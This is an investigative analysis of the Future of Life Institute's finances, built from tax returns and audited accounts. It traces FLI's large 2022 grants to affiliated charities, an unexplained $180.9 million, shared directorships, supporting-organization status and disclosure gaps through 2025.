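A charity that wants its money to last for decades normally owns shares and accepts some bad years, so keeping everything in dollars looks like the better choice mainly in hindsight. The directors would be more open to criticism if they had kept a large part of the fund in cryptocurrency, since the gift was unconditional and they were free to spread the risk. The $123.9 million listed as other assets could have been cryptocurrency, but the label alone doesn't establish that.

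### Dating the grants

Several websites compile lists of grants from tax returns, and some get the years wrong. Kindora, a site for charities seeking funding, dates the founding grant to the Lightcone Foundation to 2025 and gives FLI's annual giving as $207.1 million. The Lightcone Foundation's return shows that it received the money in 2022. FLI's total spending in 2024 was $17.4 million.

The amounts and recipients on Kindora's list are still useful because we can work out the years from other records. Of the 24 grants listed, three match FLI's 2021 return and twelve match the grants on its 2024 return, which is on Civic Intelligence. That leaves nine for 2022 and 2023.

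Grantable, a similar site, counts five grants in 2022 and four in 2023. It also calculates that FLI's giving to US organizations fell by 29.7 percent in 2024, to $6.3 million, which implies about $8.9 million in 2023. Only one set of four grants from the remaining nine adds up to that amount. It consists of $6,511,558 to the Lightcone Foundation, $2,100,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, $292,264 to CAF America and $35,000 to The Future Society. The other five grants must therefore belong to 2022:

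| Recipient in 2022 | Amount | Share of FLI's grants |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | 43.6% |
| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | $25,025,000 | 6.7% |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | 0.8% |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | 0.3% |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | under 0.1% |
| Not on Kindora's list | $180,871,303 | 48.5% |
| **Total** | **$372,709,520** | **100%** |

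The recipients' returns confirm the two largest grants. According to Civic Intelligence's copy of its 2022 return, the Lightcone Foundation reported receiving $162,587,667 from a related organization. About $112.6 million was in publicly traded securities, received in two batches, and the remaining $50.0 million was presumably cash. FLF reported $25,025,000 in contributions for 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. This exactly matches FLI's grant, so FLF had no other donors that year.

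Very little of the identified money left the founders' control. The Lightcone Foundation, FLF and the Improve the News Foundation, all of which FLI's directors help run, received $190.6 million between them. The other two recipients, the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance and Good Ventures, received less than $1.3 million. The Biocomplexity Survival Alliance used its grant to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project that sequences and stores the genes of other species. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, received support for a fellowship program for machine learning researchers.

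### The other $181 million

Neither Kindora nor Grantable names a recipient for the remaining $180.9 million. FLI's accounts group all of its 2022 grants under "grants to charitable organizations", without a breakdown.

The money probably did not go to a US donor-advised fund. The sponsors of these funds are American charities, so FLI would have to name them on Schedule I, and both sites appear to take their lists from that schedule. FLI named the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for a $10 million grant in 2021. If the money had gone to another American affiliate, FLI would also have to name it, as it names the Lightcone Foundation and FLF.

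This reasoning could be wrong if the databases are missing a row, but their lists seem to be complete for other years. The twelve grants they list for 2024 add up to $6,285,957, exactly the total for US organizations on FLI's return.

According to the same return, FLI made $7,457,618 in grants in 2024, including $1,046,661 to recipients abroad and $125,000 to individuals in the United States. The databases' lists omit the grants to foreign recipients and individuals because charities report them elsewhere on the return.

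Payments to individuals can't account for much of the gap in 2022. That year FLI announced fellowships for eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, and offered $100,000 in prizes for a contest to imagine possible futures. Even if the fellowships were generous, the total would be a tiny fraction of $180.9 million.

The most likely explanation is therefore that most or all of the money went abroad. In that case, Schedule F would leave out the recipient's name. Such a grant would be very unusual for FLI, which sent only $50,000 abroad in 2021 and about $1 million in 2024.

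The size of the sum suggests that FLI was setting up or endowing another organization, as it did with the Lightcone Foundation, rather than funding an ordinary research project. The recipient could be another affiliate, in which case FLI should have listed it on Schedule R of its 2022 return. But the amount alone can't show whether FLI's directors control the recipient, and it doesn't rule out several separate grants to independent charities.

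### The Silicon Valley Community Foundation

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds in California, received $10 million from FLI in 2021 and the same amount from the Lightcone Foundation in 2022. FLI described its grant as "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", and the Lightcone Foundation used the same phrase with its own initials.

The Lightcone Foundation explained in a note on its return that its grant was for a donor-advised fund it had set up with the community foundation, and that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. FLI's grant was probably for a similar fund, given the matching amount and wording.

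There are good practical reasons for such an arrangement. FLI had only four employees at the end of 2021, the year it announced a $25 million grant program. A large sponsor already has staff to check recipients, send payments and handle the paperwork for grants to other countries. Because the sponsor owns the money, FLI also can't take it back to cover its own bills.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily trace the money. A sponsor files a single return for all of its funds, and the return does not show which donor recommended each grant. If the community foundation's return lists $1 million to a university, the recommendation could have come from FLI, the Lightcone Foundation or any of the community foundation's many other donors. A matching amount and date in an FLI announcement can make it likely that FLI recommended the grant, but only confirmation from FLI or the recipient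 would prove it. If the university is outside the United States, its name will not appear on the return.

FLI's 2022 annual report fills some of the gap. It lists a selection of five grants, totaling $3.7 million, under the heading "amount recommended", a phrase that suits a donor-advised fund. Only one of them, $1,113,685 to Wise Ancestors, matches a grant FLI paid directly. The others include $1 million for the Foresight Institute, $450,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, and $170,000 for the University of Southern California. All three recipients are American, so FLI would have had to name them on Schedule I if it had paid them itself. None of these three grants is on Kindora's list for any year, so the Silicon Valley Community Foundation probably paid them from the fund.

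The fifth grant was $1 million for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, at the University of Cambridge. FLI could have paid it directly as a foreign grant or recommended it through the fund. Either way, a reader of American tax returns would have had almost no chance of connecting the money to FLI without FLI's annual report.

Donor-advised funds also make it easy to count money twice. The $10 million that FLI put into its fund in 2021 was an expense that year. When the sponsor later passes on $1 million of it, FLI can reasonably list the recipient among its grants, but adding that $1 million to FLI's reported expenses would count it twice.

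FLI's return for 2024 is more specific. It lists $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and names the projects the money was meant to support, including the youth advocacy group Encode, the journalism organization Tarbell and university research on the consequences of nuclear war. Using a sponsor therefore does not prevent disclosure, and FLI and the Lightcone Foundation could publish the same information about the two earlier grants.

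The Lightcone Foundation's only expense in 2022 was the $10 million it put into an account that has no payout deadline under federal law. The transfer came to about 6 percent of the foundation's income, which seems a respectable start compared with the yearly payout required of private foundations, but the money could stay in the account for years before a working charity receives any of it.

### Why FLI may have moved the money

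FLI disclosed to the IRS that it was funding its own affiliates. In the purpose column of its return, it described the two largest identified payments as grants to establish the Lightcone Foundation and to "establish and fund" FLF, and called each recipient "a related organization to FLI". The Lightcone Foundation said its purpose was to support FLF's charitable mission, mainly by making grants.

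These descriptions give the purpose of the money, but neither they nor the 2022 annual report explain why FLI needed separate organizations to hold it. In the report's opening message, Tegmark and Aguirre mention "a major organizational restructuring" and new initiatives, but the report does not name FLF or the Lightcone Foundation. It gives FLI's total expenditure for the year as $4.4 million, while the accounts show $379.0 million. The report's table covers spending on "FLI activities", which may be why it omits the grants, but the accounts show $6.3 million even without grants.

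The most favorable reading is that FLI was separating its savings from its daily work. Universities and museums often keep an endowment in a separate organization, partly so that a lawsuit against the institution can't easily reach it. FLI had reason to want similar protection because it campaigns on contentious subjects and lobbies governments. FLI says in its annual report that Buterin's gift "in part serves as an endowment" and that it covered its 2022 deficit from that endowment. Related organizations have since sent money back to FLI, which also fits this reading.

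The Lightcone Foundation's first return gives it some further support. The foundation spent nothing on salaries, fees or fundraising in 2022. It also classed all of its $147.7 million in net assets as subject to donor restrictions, whereas FLI had held the gift without any. FLI was almost certainly the only donor, so it seems to have tied the money to a purpose when making the transfer. However, the foundation reported on the form that it held no endowment. FLI may use the word loosely for money it intends to keep, while on the form it means funds that a donor or board has formally set aside.

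Tax status is another possible reason for the transfers. A gift as large as Buterin's can make a charity fail the public support test, and supporting organizations are exempt from that test. The Lightcone Foundation filed as a Type II supporting organization of FLF in 2022, and FLI was doing the same by 2024. But tax status can't fully explain the transfers. A supporting organization may hold a large fund of its own, so FLI could in principle have changed its classification and kept the money.

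A critic would say that the transfers could easily have misled a donor deciding whether FLI needed money. FLI had more than half a billion dollars at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. To account for the difference, the donor would have had to know that the Lightcone Foundation and FLF existed, find their returns and add their figures to FLI's, and the total would still have left out the $180.9 million.

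The delay in publication made this worse. The IRS received FLF's 2022 return on November 17, 2023, according to Cause IQ, and the database posted its figures on December 30. FLI had published its annual report in October. For most of 2023, the public was unlikely to learn of the transfer to FLF unless FLI announced it.

At least half of the $372.7 million that FLI's accounts record as grants in a single year went to two organizations run by four of FLI's own five directors, who could still decide how to invest or spend it. The word "grants" can also give the wrong impression that all of the money went to outside charities.

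The evidence better supports the favorable reading of the transfers' purpose than any claim that the founders took the money for themselves. At the end of the year, the Lightcone Foundation still had most of the money it had received, and it had paid none of its directors. The criticism of FLI's disclosure is much harder to answer. FLI could have explained the restructuring in a paragraph of its annual report, naming each recipient and the amount it received, without losing any of the legal or financial benefits of separate organizations.

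## The affiliated organizations and who runs them

The Lightcone Foundation's return for 2022 and FLI's accounts for 2025 list 11 organizations, besides FLI, that have at least one FLI director as a board member or officer. They include the Lightcone Foundation and FLF, which together received $187.6 million from FLI in 2022. Some of the 11 are wealthy, while one has never had any income. FLI's directors hold every board seat at some and perhaps only one at others.

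### The Lightcone Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation has its address in Sparks, Nevada. In its first year it had no employees and little more than a board and an investment portfolio. Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2022 return lists Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer and Tallinn as the fourth director. Chita-Tegmark also kept the books. The foundation counted one director as independent, presumably Tallinn.

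The foundation's return lists one hour of work a week for each of the three officers and 0.1 hours for Tallinn. It also lists 39 hours a week at related organizations for each officer, bringing all three to 40. The 39 hours look more like a standard entry than a record of their time, since FLI reported only 33 hours for Tegmark.

At the end of 2022 the foundation had no debts and $147.7 million in assets:

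| Holding | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded securities | $129,516,323 | 87.7% |
| Closely held equity (stakes with no public market) | $11,626,506 | 7.9% |
| Hedge funds | $6,484,799 | 4.4% |
| Other assets | $65,512 | under 0.1% |
| Cash | $100 | under 0.1% |

The foundation could probably have sold most of this within days. The only non-cash gifts it reported were publicly traded securities, so it probably bought the hedge fund and private stakes with cash during its first few months. The return does not name the funds or businesses, so outsiders can't check whether a director has a personal interest in one of them. The foundation did answer no to the questions about business dealings with its directors and their families.

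The foundation reported that an independent accountant had audited its accounts, but its tax return shows no audit fee. Either the bill came later or another organization paid it.

The IRS recognized the foundation's tax exemption in June 2023, according to the online profile *Lightcone Foundation*. By then the foundation had held FLI's money for at least five months. New charities commonly receive money before the IRS recognizes their exemption, because the IRS can date the exemption back to the charity's formation.

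The latest balance is much harder to establish. Civic Intelligence lists no Lightcone Foundation return after 2022, and the online profile repeats the 2022 figures. Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV*, a directory page, shows $78.7 million beside the foundation's name without indicating whether this is assets, income or grants. The balance has changed since 2022, because FLI gave the foundation another $6.5 million in 2023 and the foundation gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, equal to 31 percent of what it had held at the end of 2022. The foundation's returns for 2023 and 2024 would show its balance in those years.

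### The Future of Life Foundation

FLF also dates from 2022, and the IRS recognized its tax exemption in January 2023. Its mission is almost the same as FLI's, to steer powerful technology toward benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. Its stated methods, however, include "developing and supporting institutions", which in practice means helping new organizations start.

Tegmark was FLF's first president. Aguirre took over on October 30, 2022, and also served as secretary, according to Civic Intelligence's copy of FLF's return. Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, and Tallinn was a director without an office. FLF's board had the same members as FLI's except for Krakovna, who was only on FLI's. From the end of October, Aguirre was both president of FLF and executive director of FLI. He was still on FLF's board in 2025.

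FLF spent none of FLI's $25 million in 2022 and earned $10,877 in interest on it. FLF had no staff and kept almost all its money in savings. It said the $25 million was an operating budget for work that would begin in 2023. The money carried no donor restrictions, unlike the Lightcone Foundation's assets, so FLF's board could spend it on anything within the charity's purposes.

For later years, there is only indirect evidence of FLF's income. Impala, a company that sells data on charities, lists FLI's $25 million as 32 percent of FLF's recorded funding, which implies a total of about $78 million. Its free page names one other donor, the giving platform Every.org, which gave $100,000. If the percentage is right, about $53 million came from donors not named on that page. The Lightcone Foundation is an obvious candidate because it exists to support FLF, but this is an inference.

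Impala also lists FLI as an FLF donor in 2024. FLI's American grants that year came to only $6.3 million, and the recipients that Grantable names do not include FLF, so Impala may have dated the founding grant to the wrong year, as Kindora did with the Lightcone Foundation's.

FLF and FLI also share costs. According to FLI's 2025 accounts, FLF owed it $959,308 at the end of the year for payroll and other expenses that FLI had paid on FLF's behalf. FLI's total payroll that year was $5.0 million. The debt suggests that people on FLI's payroll do a good deal of work for FLF, but it does not show how many, because it covers more than wages and may have built up over more than one year.

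Such debts have grown quickly. FLI's affiliates together owed it $135,815 at the end of 2023 and $551,333 at the end of 2024, according to FLI's earlier audited accounts, and $1,125,225 at the end of 2025. Sharing a payroll is sensible for organizations with the same leaders because it saves each of them from hiring its own administrators, but it also means that FLI in effect lends its affiliates money until they pay it back.

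FLF's 2022 return omits most of its connections to the rest of the group. It lists only FLI as a related organization, while the Lightcone Foundation's return for the same year lists seven, including FLF. FLF also answered no when asked whether it had received a gift from a related organization, although FLI had given it $25 million. FLF's return gives its legal home as Washington, D.C., while the Lightcone Foundation's gives it as California, where FLF has its address. These look like the mistakes of a new charity filing its first return. They conceal little, since FLI named FLF as a recipient on its own return.

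### How FLI became a supporting organization

On paper, FLF is at the center of the group. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 return names FLF as the one charity it supports, and also lists FLI as a Type II supporting organization.

The Lightcone Foundation's claim to that class looks sound. It reported that its governing documents name FLF, that a majority of its directors also made up a majority of FLF's, that no disqualified persons controlled it, and that the IRS had confirmed its type in writing.

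Schedule A of the Lightcone Foundation's return lists $10 million in support for FLF in 2022, but that money went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and all of FLF's contributions that year came from FLI. The Lightcone Foundation explained in a note that it had made grants in support of FLF's mission, which it described as the same as its own. The money may have helped FLF's cause, but it did not add to FLF's own funds.

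It is harder to tell when FLI's legal category changed. According to Intellispect, the mission statement on FLI's 2021 return began with "catalyze", and it matches the wording FLI has long used about research. By 2024, according to Grantable, the statement began "to support the Future of Life Foundation". FLI's 2025 accounts classify it as a supporting organization.

The two affiliates classified FLI differently in their returns for 2022. The Lightcone Foundation listed FLI as a Type II supporting organization. FLF described FLI's main activity as supporting FLF, but gave FLI the code for an ordinary publicly supported charity.

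FLF's figures support the Lightcone Foundation's version. FLF counted only $500,718 of FLI's gift as public support, which is exactly 2 percent of FLF's total support for the year, the limit for a gift from a private donor or a supporting organization. If FLI had still been publicly supported, FLF could have counted the whole $25 million. FLI therefore probably changed class in 2022, and almost certainly before the affiliates' 2022 returns fell due in November 2023. FLI's own Schedule A for 2022 would establish the year of the change.

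After the change, FLI no longer had to pass the public support test, which Buterin's gift would have made very hard. Even if every other gift FLI received between 2017 and 2021 had counted as public, the public share of its support would have been only about 4 percent, below the 10 percent minimum. FLI's other option was to exclude the gift from the test as an unusual grant, if it qualified. As a supporting organization, FLI must instead serve FLF and must not be controlled by its large donors. Buterin has no seat on the board, and Tallinn has one of five.

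FLI probably made the change partly to protect its status, though it does not discuss the change on its finances page or mention the Lightcone Foundation or FLF there. Another possible motive was to make it easier for FLI to receive money held in Nevada. Supporting organizations must report on Schedule A whether they have funded anyone outside a short list of expected recipients, which includes other supporting organizations that serve the same charity. Once FLI was formally a supporter of FLF, the Lightcone Foundation could fund FLI without going outside that list, and it later did so on a large scale. Both motives are inferences, but the second would explain why FLI, which has dozens of staff, describes its purpose as supporting FLF, a younger charity that began with none.

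The arrangement depends on FLF's own status, because a supporting organization must serve a charity that is public for some other reason, such as passing a public support test. In 2022, 2 percent of FLF's support counted as public. FLF did not need to pass the test that year because new charities have five years to build up public support, but it will generally have to pass from 2027.

FLI's founding gift will be too old to count by then, but large gifts from FLI or the Lightcone Foundation since 2023 would still be subject to the 2 percent cap. FLF therefore needs money from outside the group, either from many small donors or from publicly supported charities. If FLF failed the test and became a private foundation, FLI and the Lightcone Foundation would each have to support a different public charity or find another basis for its own status.

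### The other affiliates

The table lists the nine other organizations. Future of Life Europe is presumably the Future of Life Institute Europe named in the Lightcone Foundation's return. The last column gives the earliest year in which a return, grant or set of accounts mentions each organization, which may be later than its founding.

| Organization | Purpose | Place | FLI directors in charge or on the board | First mention |
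|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the News Foundation | Free access to unbiased news | New Castle, Delaware | Tegmark, president | 2020 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Helping ensure that AI is beneficial | Wilmington, Delaware | Tegmark, president and treasurer | 2022 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | Furthering civil liberties | Dover, Delaware | Tegmark, president | 2022 |
| Social AI Research Institute | Research on making artificial social agents beneficial | Newark, Delaware | Chita-Tegmark, president; Tegmark, secretary and treasurer | 2022 |
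| Future of Life Europe | Grantmaking | Geneva, Switzerland | Aguirre, director | 2022 |
| Wise Ancestors | Conserving biodiversity | – | Aguirre, director | 2022 |
| Future of Life Asia | – | – | Aguirre, director | 2025 |
| Future of Life Action and Research | – | – | Aguirre, director | 2025 |
| Windfall Trust | Sharing the economic gains from AI | – | Aguirre, director | 2025 |

The four Delaware charities are mostly small. The Beneficial AI Foundation, tax-exempt since March 2023, has $721,000 in assets and took in $125,000 in the year of its latest return, according to PlainCharity's *Beneficial AI Foundation*. In 2024 it gave $360,300 to two recipients and did not accept unsolicited proposals, according to an AI-written summary on Impala. At the end of 2025 it owed FLI $163,034 for shared costs.

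The Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute file Form 990-EZ, a short version of the return for charities with less than $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets. Tegmark reported working 0.2 hours a week for the Civil Liberties Foundation in 2023 and 2024.

The Social AI Research Institute had no income from 2022 to 2024, according to Civic Intelligence. Tegmark covered its start-up costs with a loan, and by the end of 2024 it owed him $6,361. He and his wife, Chita-Tegmark, were the only people listed as its officers or directors, so no one else had a say in approving the loan. The loan is trivial in size and has so far cost Tegmark money, but if the institute ever received a large grant, the couple would decide how to spend it.

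The Delaware addresses are a poor guide to where anyone works. The Social AI Research Institute lists a Newark address on its return but reports that Tegmark keeps its books at MIT's address in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Common control and shared directors

Under Form 990's rules, a nonprofit can count as controlling another if most of the other's directors are also its own directors, officers or employees. Both people at the Social AI Research Institute, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, are FLI directors, so FLI counts as controlling the institute, even if FLI's board has never voted on anything it does. The institute does not count as controlling FLI, because the two hold only two of FLI's five board seats.

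The Lightcone Foundation's return follows this pattern. It lists FLI, FLF, the Lightcone Foundation and the Geneva organization as controlling one another and the Delaware charities, but lists none of the Delaware charities as controlling any of those four. This suggests FLI's directors or staff held most of the seats at every organization on the list in 2022. The full board lists for the three Delaware charities with Tegmark as president would show who else had a vote.

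A single shared director is a much weaker tie. If Aguirre is the only person from FLI on the board of the Windfall Trust or Wise Ancestors, the other directors can outvote him, and FLI does not control that organization. He could still have plenty of influence as the director closest to a funder. FLI paid for the launch of Wise Ancestors in 2022 and gave it about $169,000 more in 2024. Without evidence about the Windfall Trust's other directors, it would be a mistake to add its assets to FLI's as though one board controlled both.

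Future of Life Action and Research falls between these cases. FLI's 2025 accounts list it as a related organization and show that it owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs. But accounting rules define related parties more broadly than Form 990 does, and can include an organization that another party influences but does not control.

Neither list is complete. The 2025 accounts list only the boards that FLI's executive director sits on, so they leave out the four charities that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark lead, except to record the Beneficial AI Foundation's debt. The Lightcone Foundation's list is wider but three years older. Searching by a person's name can also miss organizations. Civic Intelligence's page on Tegmark omits FLF, probably because FLF's return printed the date he stepped down as part of his name.

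The Geneva organization may be the most important body in the table because it is the most likely recipient of the $180.9 million that FLI seems to have sent abroad in 2022. It was the only foreign affiliate on the Lightcone Foundation's list that year, and its only listed activity was grantmaking. If it did receive the money, nearly all of FLI's 2022 grants went to organizations that FLI's directors controlled. The American filings do not name the recipient, so confirming this would require the Geneva organization's accounts or a statement from FLI.

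### Grants to a charity that Tegmark leads

FLI has given the Improve the News Foundation $8.3 million in three grants: $3.25 million in 2021, $2.95 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023. Tegmark was the foundation's president throughout. None of FLI's identified grants for 2022 and 2023 went to the three other Delaware charities.

The grants were large compared with FLI's usual giving. The 2021 grant was 20 percent of FLI's spending that year. In 2023 FLI made $9.2 million in grants, of which $6.5 million went to the Lightcone Foundation. The Improve the News Foundation received 78 percent of the rest, leaving less than $600,000 for all other recipients.

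FLI has published little about why it chose the charity. Future of Life Institute's *Improve the News Foundation* (2024), a short page on the $3.25 million grant, describes it as general support for work that helps people "understand the world in a nuanced way". The page went up in April 2024, more than two years after the year of the grant, and does not mention that Tegmark runs the recipient. Kindora gives a somewhat narrower purpose, "improved truth-finding tools", and says that the 2022 grant was for efforts to improve the information ecosystem. (FLI's page also uses the heading "amount recommended", although FLI paid this grant directly. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a grant came from a donor-advised fund.)

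FLI has not made public how it approved the grants. The conflict-of-interest policy on its website dates from February 2024, after all three grants. FLI could easily have arranged a proper vote. If Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had both recused themselves, Aguirre, Tallinn and Krakovna would still have been a majority of the board without a conflict, unless one of them also had a role at the Improve the News Foundation. FLI's minutes should show whether the couple left the room, and whether the others compared the project with anything else the money could have funded.

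There is no sign that Tegmark profited. The charity paid him nothing from 2020 to 2023, and he reported working there two hours a week from 2021 to 2023. Its work is also somewhat related to FLI's mission, since people who can't agree on basic facts will struggle to agree on how to govern a dangerous technology.

But a director can have a conflict of interest without being paid. Someone who founds or leads a project usually wants it to succeed and tends to overrate it, and other applicants for FLI's money did not have their president on the board that awarded it. FLI could address much of this concern by stating on its grant page that Tegmark leads the charity and naming the directors who approved each grant.

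## Audited accounts and the Institute's own statements, 2023 to 2025

FLI ended 2022 with $11.6 million and spent $79.9 million over the next three years. Nearly all of the difference came from the Lightcone Foundation, the Nevada charity to which FLI had given $162.6 million in 2022. On its finances page, FLI calls the source of this money an endowment and does not mention the foundation.

### Where the income came from

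On its earlier finances page, the Future of Life Institute put its 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000 and wrote that the difference between income and spending "was covered out of our endowment". But the Future of Life Institute's audited accounts for 2024 show $21,136,620 in donor contributions. The two figures are compatible, because $21,050,000 of the contributions consisted of donated investments:

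$21,136,620 − $21,050,000 = $86,620.

FLI described the numbers on its page as approximate and unaudited, so $85,000 is a fair rounding. The exact figure, $86,620, also appears in Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2024 tax return, on a line that excludes gifts from related organizations.

The same subtraction works for 2023. FLI received $4,874,714, including $4,250,000 in donated investments. The remaining $624,714 is the amount FLI gave as its 2023 income, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders.

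The donated investments came from the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's profile *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $21,050,000 and $4,250,000. FLI's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), confirms the larger one. FLI declared about €20.3 million in donations for 2024, including €20.2 million from the foundation.

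According to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts, "several grants" from the Lightcone Foundation totaled $45,197,838, and one donor accounted for 99 percent of revenue.

| Contributions to FLI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Lightcone Foundation | $4,250,000 | $21,050,000 | $45,197,838 |
| From everyone else | $624,714 | $86,620 | $36,821 |
| Total | $4,874,714 | $21,136,620 | $45,234,659 |
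| Lightcone Foundation's share | 87.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Everyone else gave $748,155 over the three years. One individual gave $600,000 of that in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch. The remaining donors gave about $148,000 in total, slightly more than FLI's average daily spending in 2025.

In 2023 FLI and the Lightcone Foundation, two charities with mostly the same directors, made large grants to each other. The financial statements don't explain why. If the dates worked out from the grant lists are right, FLI gave the foundation $6.5 million that year, $2.3 million more than the foundation gave FLI. FLI paid for most of its work by selling its own investments, which fell from $11.4 million to $1.0 million. By the end of the year its net assets would have covered less than four weeks of spending, so from 2024 it could not have continued on the same scale without the foundation's money.

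### What FLI calls its endowment

FLI's balance sheet shows no apparent endowment. At the end of 2025, FLI had $5.7 million in assets, including $2.9 million in cash, and no investments. It calculated that $4.1 million was available to meet its expenses over the following year, enough for about a month at the 2025 rate of spending. FLI also answered no on its 2024 tax return when asked whether it held an endowment, directly or through a related organization.

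The endowment on the finances page must therefore belong to other organizations, chiefly the Lightcone Foundation. On its current page, the Future of Life Institute has replaced "our endowment" with "our funds functioning as an endowment". In accounting, the new phrase usually describes money that a charity's own board has chosen to invest for the long term and may spend whenever it likes. The directors may think of the Lightcone Foundation's portfolio this way, but legally it isn't FLI's. If the foundation's board decided to fund someone else, FLI would have no obvious claim to the money.

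In defense of the wording, most visitors probably want to know who pays for FLI, and it answers that question. Most of the money does trace back to Buterin's gift, and there is no new major donor behind the "endowment". The foundation's board also overlaps heavily with FLI's, so the foundation is unlikely to refuse to fund FLI.

But the wording would mislead anyone who checked it against the 2024 accounts. A reader of the earlier page would expect a deficit of about $17 million, but the accounts show a surplus of $3.9 million because accountants treat a grant from a separate charity as income. The page doesn't explain this difference. The reader might also assume that FLI has a large fund of its own, when it has enough money for one month and depends on another charity for the rest.

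The current page is better on spending and worse on income. It gives spending in dollars, taken from the audited accounts, and links to FLI's latest tax return, but it no longer gives a figure for income. FLI says only that it "engaged in limited fundraising in 2025", a year in which donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave $36,821. It also mentions more than 1,800 donations since 2014 from a wide range of donors. This is presumably true, but it gives readers very little idea of where the money comes from, because one donor supplies 99 percent of it. FLI could fix most of this by adding a sentence that names the foundation and states the size of its grant and its relationship to FLI.

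### How spending grew

FLI's spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The table gives the main items in millions of dollars, rounded.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
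| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **16.3** | **17.4** | **46.2** |

Grants account for about two-thirds of the increase in 2025. They fell in 2024 only because the 2023 figure includes the $6.5 million for the Lightcone Foundation. Excluding that grant, FLI's giving rose from $2.7 million in 2023 to $26.7 million in 2025.

The 2025 accounts do not name the recipients. They list grants that FLI received from related parties but none that it made to them. Accounting rules require charities to disclose material related-party transactions, so most or all of the $26.7 million probably went to organizations outside the group. That would be a marked change from 2022, when affiliates received at least half of FLI's grants. FLI's 2025 tax return should name the American recipients.

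Marketing spending tripled to $5.8 million, more than FLI spent on its own staff. Payroll rose by 41 percent. Management and general costs rose from $1.6 million to $1.9 million, but their share of spending fell from 9 percent to 4 percent because grants grew much faster.

Consulting made up most of the $2,032,368 that FLI's 2024 accounts list as "legal and professional" expenses. FLI's tax return for that year reports $1,488,598 for consulting and $277,827 for lobbying. Legal fees were $144,247, or 7 percent of the total, and smaller sums for human resources and investment management make up the rest. FLI's best-paid contractors that year included Mithril Security, which received $1.5 million for research on the security of computing hardware, and the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which received $1.1 million. The 2025 accounts do not break down that year's $4.4 million in this way.

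### Different totals for the same grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published two versions of its 2023 accounts. The first, a short set of statements without an auditor's report, lists $9,856,990 in grants. The audited version lists $9,199,231. The difference of $657,759 is within a dollar of the $657,760 that the audited version lists separately as "contracts and awards". FLI evidently counted these payments as grants at first and then moved them to its other programs.

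The two versions also differ by about $3,155 in total expenses and in investment gains. This is the amount of depreciation in the audited version, so FLI seems to have first deducted depreciation from its investment gains and later counted it as an expense. Neither change affects net assets, which are $1,207,674 in both versions. FLI reported the audited total for expenses to the IRS, according to ProPublica's copy of the return. There is no sign that a grant went missing between the two versions, but FLI could have prevented the question by explaining the differences in a short note.

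Contracts and awards cause the same trouble for 2024, when FLI produced three different totals for its grants:

- The accounts give $7,262,618 and leave out all contracts and awards.
- The tax return gives $7,457,618, because it counts $195,000 of the contracts and awards as grants and the remaining $990,295 as service contracts.
- The earlier finances page gives 49 percent of spending, which works out at about $8.4 million and includes all contracts and awards.

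On the current finances page, FLI puts contracts and awards under "contract & professional fees". A visitor comparing the two pages would therefore underestimate the growth in grants in 2025 and overestimate the growth in fees.

### Cost sharing

The debts between FLI and its affiliates come from cost-sharing agreements. If FLI paid someone $100,000 a year and that person spent one day a week working for FLF, FLI would record $80,000 as its own payroll and $20,000 as a debt owed by FLF. FLI can also owe FLF, for example when FLF pays a consultant who works for FLI.

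The balances in FLI's accounts show only what was unpaid on December 31. If FLF had paid its share in full the day before, the accounts would show no debt, even if FLI's employees had worked for FLF all year. The total cost of the shared work could therefore be much higher than the year-end balance.

Affiliates owed FLI $1.1 million at the end of 2025, twice as much as a year earlier, which could mean more sharing, slower repayment or both. The debt made up a fifth of FLI's assets. The notes mention no repayment dates or interest. FLI probably runs little risk of losing the money, since FLF began with $25 million, but FLI has a good reason to collect it because its own reserves would last a month.

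### How long the money would last

Because FLI itself holds so little, its future depends mainly on how much the Lightcone Foundation has left. Kindora appears to list the foundation's assets as $174.4 million, yearly revenue as $9.7 million and yearly expenses as $34.1 million. It dates these figures to 2026, which can't be right, because the grants to FLI on the same page match FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024.

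The $34.1 million in expenses must be for 2024. Kindora lists $46.0 million in grants for the two years together, and FLI received $21.05 million of that in 2024, which leaves at most $24.9 million for the other year. The assets are probably those at the end of 2024. The foundation had $147.7 million two years earlier, so it must have made large investment gains to have more after these grants. That is plausible because it held mostly publicly traded securities, and US shares rose by more than 20 percent in both years.

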